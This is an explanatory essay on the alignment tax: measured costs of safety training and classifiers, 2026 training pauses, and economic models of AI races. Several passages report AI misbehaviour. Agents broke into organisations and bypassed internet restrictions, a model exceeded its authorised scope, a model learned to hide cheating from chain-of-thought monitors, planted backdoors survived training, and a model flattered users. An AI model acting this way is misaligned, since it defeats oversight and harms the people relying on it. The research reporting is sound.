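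In a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, Christiano, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, described two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, which according to the EA Forum could mean persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In the ten-country example, a treaty gets countries to pay c, while research on substitutes reduces c.

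LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two limiting cases. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximum tax, aligning a system removes all its performance, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between. It doesn't have to reach zero, because the aim, according to LessWrong, is a tax low enough for developers to accept.

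### Computing, refusals and readable reasoning

A safety method can have a low alignment tax of one kind and a high tax of another. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, describes three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort that go into alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned enough to release.

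AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. It rates one example approach, training advanced AI systems to have human values, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not competitive on date, because the approach is probably harder to get right than others.

The computing part of the development tax used to be small. To make InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using answers that people had written and people's rankings of the model's own answers. For the largest version, this took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is one day at a million billion calculations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. This doesn't include the cost of the human raters.

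A developer pays for training once but for screening every time somebody uses the model. In early 2025 Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block those that would help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

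Anthropic published a successor in January 2026. It checks every exchange with a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more. Anthropic puts the extra running cost at about 1% and the refusal rate at 0.05%, or about 500 refusals per million requests, down from 3,800.

Developers may also have to give up some kinds of training. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which people or other models can check for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat without mentioning it. They advised developers not to train strongly against the chain of thought, even though this can improve behaviour at first, and called the improvement they give up a "monitorability tax". Later work at OpenAI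 found another form of this tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing to run.

### How much ability does safety training cost?

The performance tax is the easiest part to measure. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it over a set of general tests:

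tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If the score rises, the tax is negative. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the loss, makes the same comparison on reasoning tests but counts only a drop as a tax.

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study the tax, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). One of their methods was to give a model a long prompt with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. According to Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), this reduced large models' performance only slightly. On one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, the loss did not depend on the model's size.

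InstructGPT's training made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text. Later in 2022, Anthropic tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for giving the kinds of answers people prefer. Canale reports that this training lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. This suggested that the tax might disappear as models grew.

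The tax was much larger in some experiments on reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to reason. That training had raised the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models.

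Huang's team then trained the model on 1,000 examples of refusals, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. Training on short, direct refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average test score fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model had learned to reason. With a second set of examples, which included long reasoning before each refusal, the score fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

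The larger loss probably came partly from the crude method. Every example in the first set contained the same short piece of reasoning, so the model may have learned to stop thinking as well as to refuse. One of the three tests also has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 13% meant eight more wrong answers. But Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two other models. One of them, derived from DeepSeek's R1, lost only one point on a science test after training on the longer refusals, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

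Sun's team tried to reduce the loss by changing the training itself. Each step of safety training moves a model's parameters in the direction that improves safety fastest, and part of that movement may damage other abilities. The team estimated the directions that matter for general abilities from a few hundred examples and removed that part of each step. If g is the safety step and u is a direction of length 1 that matters for some ability, the new step is

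g′ = g − (g·u)u

If g is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then g·u is 3 and g′ is (0, 4). Using g′ moves the model as far as g would in the second direction, but not at all in the first. The method protects only the abilities that the examples represent, and the protection is approximate because the important directions shift as the model learns.

Ordinary safety training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a test of resistance to harmful requests from 44.8 to 90.5, but lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 57.3. With the new method, the two scores were 87.4 and 63.0. The model's score for handling deliberately altered wording fell from 77.6 to about 70 with both methods. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with the new method, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training, so the new method replaced some of the performance tax with a development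 tax.

The method's headline result, an average gain of 43% instead of 34% after two stages of safety training, is less informative. It averages the percentage change on ten tests, some of safety and some of ability. About 7.5 points of the 9-point improvement come from one test of factual knowledge, on which the model answered 3% of questions correctly instead of 0.5%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests.

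Developers can also start alignment work during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, such as making a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own.

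A model without the extra documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with them. On questions from textbooks that the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models received the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

The extra documents lowered the average score on seven general tests from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the researchers added them only near the end of training. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run of each kind, so some of this loss may be due to chance. The score on one of the tests, which measures everyday physical reasoning, fell further, from 66% to 55%.

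| Study | Model and method | Safety result | Ability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 0.8% | Three reasoning tests: 63.4% → 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, longer refusals | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 30.8% | Three reasoning tests: 63.4% → 56.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training | Resistance to harmful requests: 44.8 → 90.5 | Following instructions: 64.3 → 57.3 |
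| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, altered steps | Resistance to harmful requests: 44.8 → 87.4 | Following instructions: 64.3 → 63.0 |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, documents throughout training | Misaligned choices: 34% → 9% | Seven general tests: 49% → 45% |

General tests can miss part of the tax because few of their questions trigger a model's safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used harmless questions that sound dangerous. They asked four open models 300 of these questions in each of six languages, and asked the same questions of copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful, and the researchers measured this part of the tax by how often it preferred the copy's answer.

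Yoon and colleagues found that the alignment tax was generally higher in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, and in most cases speakers of those languages also got less protection. One model, Qwen3, had a low tax in some languages only because its safeguards rarely took effect in them. On two of the three sets of questions, refusals explained little of the loss. The safety-trained models answered but tended to leave out detail and practical steps, which a count of refusals would have missed.

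### What OpenAI and Anthropic paid in 2026

None of these experiments measures what developers lose by waiting. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused some of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

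On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

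Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Two weeks is about 4% of a year, far less than the 50% in Yudkowsky's proposition. But the September pause had no fixed end, and the cost of shelving a model depends on what it would have earned and how soon a replacement is ready. Some of the cost should also be counted as a cost of security rather than alignment, because better isolation would have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do.

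OpenAI and Anthropic accepted these delays after embarrassing incidents, when carrying on would also have hurt them. They might be less willing to wait if the only warning were a worrying test result, especially with a competitor close behind.

### Is the tax falling?

The best evidence that the alignment tax has fallen comes from Anthropic's classifiers, whose extra running cost dropped from about 24% to about 1% in a year. The cost of solar panels never fell nearly that fast, but the classifiers are a single product, and both figures come from Anthropic.

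Automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do the research themselves, might lower the alignment tax more broadly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and cover AI research in general, so they don't show how much the alignment tax has fallen.

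Automation could make alignment research much faster without reducing the relative tax. Suppose it takes 12 months to make a model capable and another 3 to align it, a delay of 25%. If AI makes both kinds of work three times as fast, they take 4 months and 1 month, and the delay is still 25%. If capability work becomes three times as fast but alignment work only one and a half times as fast, alignment takes 2 months and the delay rises to 50%.

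Alignment work may well speed up less, because its results are harder to check than a gain in speed or ability. A developer also has to consider whether the AI doing the research is itself misaligned. But Leike suggests that performance taxes may not matter much for automated alignment research, presumably because a model used only in-house does not have to beat a competitor's product.

### Alignment as a selling point

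*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong post by Cameron Berg and colleagues, argues that some alignment methods make AI systems more capable, so developers would have a commercial reason to use them even if they cared little about safety.

People preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For this kind of alignment, c was below zero, as it was for the pump sprays that replaced CFC aerosols. The commercial case for alignment should get stronger as businesses give AI agents more to do, since they don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions while handling their accounts. GPT-6.1 Astra had a fault of this kind, which would have worried customers as well as safety researchers.

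But customers pay only for what they notice and care about, and sometimes they prefer the less aligned model. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it within days. The model had learned to do this partly from users' thumbs-up ratings. Customers also gain little from safeguards that protect other people, such as a classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons.

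Rare failures don't affect sales much either. Suppose a model sabotages one task in a million. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 0.1% chance of encountering the problem, so fixing it would win the developer few sales. But a billion tasks would include about a thousand cases of sabotage. Developers are therefore likely to earn a commercial bonus for making models reliable in everyday use, but not for preventing rare or hidden failures, which could do the most harm.

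### Why there is no price yet for assured alignment

In 1986 DuPont could estimate the price of CFC substitutes because it knew which chemicals it would make. AI developers don't know what would assure the alignment of a system whose work people can no longer check, so they can't estimate the cost of doing so in the same way. Researchers have instead measured what developers give up to make a system do better on particular safety tests.

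Those tests cover a small part of alignment. Huang and colleagues count a model as safer if it gives fewer harmful answers, and one of their examples of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word. A model could refuse all such questions and still deceive its developers about something important. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can improve while the qualities they are meant to measure remain uncertain. They also note that the best models score similarly on many ability tests, which makes small differences hard to interpret. A real loss of ability could therefore go unnoticed.

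Most of the experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones. Canale proposes to measure how B, the effort needed to keep a particular risk below a fixed level, grows with a model's size N:

B = aN^α

If the exponent α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In data on small text classifiers, he found that the computing needed to defend them against attacks grew with an exponent of 0.6, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. For open models with up to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was close to zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky statements about how the model would behave. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether the true exponent is below 1.

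These results are encouraging, but the riskiest problems may not show up in small models. Suppose controlling one risk takes an effort of 10N^0.5 and controlling another takes N^1.2. The second risk accounts for 9% of the total effort when N is 1 and 93% when N is 1,000. Measurements on small models would mostly reflect the first risk, so the total effort would seem to grow slowly. Canale makes no claim about whether leading models are in this position.

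He also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in models of five sizes. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but it survived in four of the five models when the safety training did not target the trigger. A developer worried about an undiscovered flaw is in the second situation, and has to put effort into finding the flaw before it can know how much work the repair will take.

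## How small must the alignment tax be to survive a winner-take-all race?

In a winner-take-all race, most of the gain goes to whoever finishes first, so even a small alignment tax can be too much for a developer if it turns first place into second. The largest tax developers will accept depends mainly on how dangerous they think skipping safety would be and how much a small lead improves their chance of winning.

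### Two equal labs

As an illustration, suppose two equally capable labs race for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both take care, each wins with probability 1/2 and so expects 1/2. A lab that skips safety raises its chance of winning to 1/2 + d. If it wins, however, its system causes a disaster with probability p, and then the lab gets nothing. It therefore expects (1/2 + d)(1 − p). Staying safe is the best reply to a safe rival only if this is no more than 1/2, which means

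d ≤ p / (2(1 − p))

Here d is the alignment tax, measured as how much being safe lowers a lab's chance of winning. If p is 10%, the lab will accept a d of at most 5.6 percentage points. If p is 1%, it will accept at most 0.5 points.

The lab bases this choice on its own estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the true risk is 10% and the alignment tax is 3 points. A lab that knows the true risk chooses safety, but a lab that thinks the risk is 1% skips it. Convincing the second lab of the true risk would make it choose safety, and so would cutting the tax to below half a point.

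If the rival has already skipped safety, a safe lab expects 1/2 − d and one that also skips expects (1 − p)/2, so the limit on d becomes p/2, or 5 points at a risk of 10%. When safety lowers a lab's chance of winning by between 5 and 5.6 points, each lab stays safe only if it thinks the other will too. Above 5.6 points both skip, and each expects 0.45 instead of the 0.5 it would expect if both stayed safe.

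A lab that dreads disaster will accept a larger alignment tax. If it counts a disaster as a loss as large as the prize, the largest tax it will accept at a 10% risk rises from 5.6 to 12.5 points. But neither figure includes the harm to everyone else, which could be far larger than any prize, so a lab can judge its own interests correctly and still take a gamble that is terrible for the world.

### Capability, enmity and the number of teams

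Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it in full. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

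Teams also differ in enmity, e, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an e of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team, Δ, divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then the same amount. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s. It accepts only if es is no more than Δ, so the leader can't go above Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

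Averaging over all the capabilities that n teams might have gives the overall risk. If m stands for μ/e and is at least 1,

risk = 1 − m/(n + 1) + (m − 1)^(n+1) / ((n + 1)m^n)

Complete safety lowers a team's score by 1 point, and the highest possible capability is μ points, so the alignment tax as a share of that maximum is 1/μ.

| Cost of complete safety, as a share of the highest possible capability | Disaster risk with 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
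|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 42% | 83% |
| 50% | 42% | 23% | 67% |
| 20% | 19% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% | 12% |

With two bitter rivals and a small tax, the risk is about equal to the tax, so reducing the risk to 1% would require reducing the tax to about 1%. More teams increase the risk because the two best are likely to be closer together. The formula depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the tax.

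These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a system built with no safety effort is certain to cause a disaster and that each team makes one choice it can't revise.

Bova and colleagues study the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2020, as a way to reduce enmity. Developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes, which makes coming second less bad. Suppose every team promises half the prize and values each donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it keeps. Enmity then falls from 1 to 0.56, and with two teams and a tax of 20%, the risk of disaster falls from 19% to 11%.

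In the model, firms often gain by joining such a scheme, especially when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues acknowledge the scheme's obvious weakness, which is that a firm with a windfall that large might become powerful enough to break its promise.

### A speed penalty when safety costs no money

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models the money that safety costs separately from the time it takes. In each round of the race, two companies share a benefit b in proportion to their speeds. A safe company pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s. The last two columns below use b = 4 and s = 1.5.

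| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff per round | If safety costs 1 | If safety is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A safe company is slower than an unsafe rival, so even when safety costs nothing, it earns less in every round and loses the final prize, which goes to whoever finishes first. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund could pay the cost of safety, c, but the safe company would still be slower.

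*To regulate or not*, an earlier paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), models when companies would choose safety anyway. In the model, an unsafe company has probability p of losing everything it has gained, and companies tend to copy whichever competitors do best. If the race is short and the final prize dominates, both companies do better with safety when p is above 1 − 1/s, but copying leads them to it only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5 the thresholds are 33% and 78%, and between them companies end up unsafe although they would all be better off safe.

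Reducing the speed penalty does little to fix this. If unsafe companies are only 1% faster, safety is better for both companies once the risk is above 1%, but they still won't choose it unless the risk is above 67%. This is because a company that is even slightly faster always takes the whole prize, and only an exact tie would change that.

In the two-lab illustration, by contrast, a slightly faster lab is only slightly more likely to win. Real races are probably closer to this, because research is unpredictable and customers can switch to a better product later. But if a narrow lead is decisive, reducing the tax from large to small may achieve very little.

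The length of the race matters too. In simulations with a 60% risk, safe companies did better than unsafe ones when the prize was so distant that earnings in each round counted for more. In short races at the same risk, unsafe companies took over. Adding companies that start safe and then copy their rival's last move didn't help, though this strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games.

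Han and colleagues also conclude that below the lower threshold, unsafe development is better for everyone in the race and regulation does harm. They measure welfare by the companies' average payoff, so the conclusion does not apply to a disaster that hurts the public.

### A tax that grows with performance

The models so far treat the tax as fixed, but it may rise as systems improve. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

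performance = B·X_p^β

safety = A·X_s^α·performance^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing spent on each, and A and B are constants. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance. The exponent θ is the size of the safety tax, which sets how quickly safety falls as performance rises. It could be negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which people are unlikely to buy unless it is both capable and safe.

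Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab doubles its computing for performance. To stay equally safe, it has to multiply its computing for safety by 2^θ, which is about 1.4 if θ is 0.5, 2 if θ is 1, and 4 if θ is 2. With θ at 2, a lab that now uses 5% as much computing for safety as for performance would need 80% as much after four doublings. Developers who accept the alignment tax today may therefore reject it within the next few generations of models.

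Jensen and colleagues find that when the labs are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is above α/β. Above that threshold, the safety gained when labs cut back on performance outweighs the safety lost when they spend less on safety, and cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous. They chose the values of θ to explore the model and did not measure them.

They also find that a large enough subsidy for one lab can bring the risk as close to zero as one likes, because the other labs can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can concentrate on safety. The subsidy ends the race but doesn't reduce the alignment tax. A modest subsidy can increase the risk, even if it goes to a lab that is somewhat more cautious than its competitors.

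### Can safety research keep up?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. While the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm that wants to avoid this risk has to slow down from 1 to g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The alignment tax in this model is therefore the lost speed, 1 − g.

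A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Suppose disaster strikes at the same rate, called the hazard, however far the leader is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither firm would change alone. Between these values, both racing and pacing are possible.

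For example, suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% and the hazard is 1% a year. The firms cannot sustain pacing if the tax is above 10%, and they will not both race forever if it is below 5%. Between 5% and 10%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. In one of the paper's worked cases, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

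On these assumptions, a small enough tax ends the race. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap between capability and safety, a slow enough rise leaves racing an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the fastest possible development. As g approaches 1, a racing firm gains less by outrunning safety, but it also pulls ahead of safety more slowly and so runs less risk. Because the gain and the risk shrink together, the risk need not outweigh the gain. Faster safety research still makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder, but it may not stop the race by itself.

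Pacing is also harder when firms can hide what they have built. If a firm can race in secret for a time L before its rival notices, it gains a lead of L(1 − g). When L is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress with a tax of 50%, and about 18 days with a tax of 10%. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if L is below some limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

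*Racing to the precipice* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. Its teams choose only once, so a team that learns it is in a close race can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a firm can hold back for as long as it sees its rival doing so. Their result seems more relevant to companies that release several models a year, provided that a firm can still catch up after it discovers that its rival has cheated.

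They assume that safety research advances at no cost to the firms, which makes restraint look easier than it is. They also assume that firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, which makes restraint look harder than it would be for firms that also cared about the public.

### What a month of delay has to achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a quantitative model of a race between three labs. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Faster research leaves less time to learn about safety before the most dangerous systems arrive.

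Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). To maximise their joint payoff, the three labs would delay another month if that lowered H by at least 0.0025, enough to offset the cost of waiting for their profits. When they race, each lab requires a reduction of about 0.083. The threshold rises by 0.005 because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and by 0.075 because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning. At the racing pace, another month of delay by all three labs would cut the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but none has reason to delay alone.

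| Case | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs, head starts half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
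| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The labs in the table spend 5% of their computing on safety. If a regulator made all of them spend 25%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by spending more on capability too. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% requirement would lower the risk to 4.1%. So in this model, a fivefold increase in safety spending reduces the risk much less than an agreement to slow down.

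The best common rule, however, allows the labs to use less than a thousandth of their computing on capability, which amounts to a near-halt lasting years. A rule that delayed arrival by up to a year seems easier to imagine, but it would still leave a 47% risk.

Restraint by one lab lowers the risk even less. If a single lab adopts the share from the best common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised safety controls and audits, but Gan expects no slowdown from it because it sets no limit on speed.

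Open source would slow the labs as much as the best common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. The labs would also be advancing a shared technology, so each would bear the full effect of the hazard it added. Gan warns that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign competitors can read what the labs publish. Any of these could bring back a reason to race.

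All of these figures rest on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the value of a head start so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability. The model therefore calculates how strong the incentive would have to be for labs to race this fast, and doesn't predict that they will. If the race took less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no value of a head start would produce that pace. Labs in the model also can't change their research share partway through, whereas real labs can.

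Gan recalculates the results with a racing risk of 25%. The best common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, and a racing lab accepts a month of delay if the delay lowers H by 0.017. Agreement still does better than racing, but the gap is much smaller.

These calculations also allow a rough conversion of the two-lab limit into months. In Gan's main case, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. If κ is the natural logarithm of the monthly multiplier, one of two equal labs will accept a delay of t months, while its rival stays safe, only if it believes the risk of skipping safety is at least

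(1 − e^(−κt)) / 2

The main case uses a κ of 0.075, while the lower-risk case implies a κ of about 0.01.

| Delay caused by safety | Risk a lab must believe in, main case | Risk a lab must believe in, lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Three months | 10% | 1.4% |
| One year | 30% | 5.5% |
| Two years | 42% | 10% |

OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 would have been acceptable to a lab with fairly modest fears. If head starts matter as much as in the main case, a lab would need much greater fears to accept a two-year delay, which Yudkowsky thought an aligned system might need. The two columns differ by a factor of four or more, so better evidence on the value of a head start would help as much as better measurements of the tax.

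### People and language models in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of Han's race. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize of 100, which the players split if they were level. A winner who had played Unsafe could then lose everything. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

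Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks also did not predict how they played.

The experiment's rules gave players a good reason to play Unsafe at least once, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore risk in a race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who always plays Safe against an opponent who does the same shares the prize and expects 59 points in total. Against the same opponent, a player who plays Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of losing it, and expects about 99 points. Playing Unsafe in every round would bring an expected total of only 12. The experiment is therefore a better test of how people respond to a small, decisive advantage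 than of whether they would accept a 90% risk.

The opponent's behaviour mattered more. Among the 338 participants analysed, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by roughly 80–90%. Players who had chosen Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later. The effect of the opponent's choice fits the two-lab illustration, in which a lab will give up less to stay safe if its rival has skipped safety.

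The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again with new participants.

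Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, some of them in groups of three to five. Models that played Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules accurately but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected payoff. Describing the same game differently could change what they did. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. That caution seems right, since a model that can't keep track of who is ahead is a poor guide to how a company would respond to a rival's lead.

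## Can cheaper safety leave total risk unchanged or higher?

A developer that adopts a safety method may treat it as a reason to deploy more capable systems. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective measure makes each risky act less dangerous. It can offset some or all of the benefit of a lower alignment tax.

Suppose a developer deploys 10 units of capability, and each unit adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total risk of 10%. Researchers then halve the risk per unit. The total risk falls to 5% if the developer still deploys 10 units, and to 7.5% if it deploys 15. With 20 units the total risk is back at 10%, and with 30 it is 15%.

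### How far would a developer go?

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell works out what a single developer would choose. C is the level of capability, measured so that each extra unit is worth the same to the developer, and S is the amount of safety work that others have done. The system avoids a catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), so doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is

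(C + k)e^(−C/S)

A little more capability raises the first factor in proportion to 1/(C + k) and lowers the second in proportion to 1/S. The developer stops adding capability when the two effects are equal, at C = S − k. If S is below k, it deploys nothing.

| Safety work (S) | Risk if k = 1 | Risk if k = 1 and C can't exceed 3 | Risk if k = 0 | Risk if k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 63% | 86% |
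| 2 | 39% | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| 8 | 58% | 31% | 63% | 68% |
| 16 | 61% | 17% | 63% | 65% |

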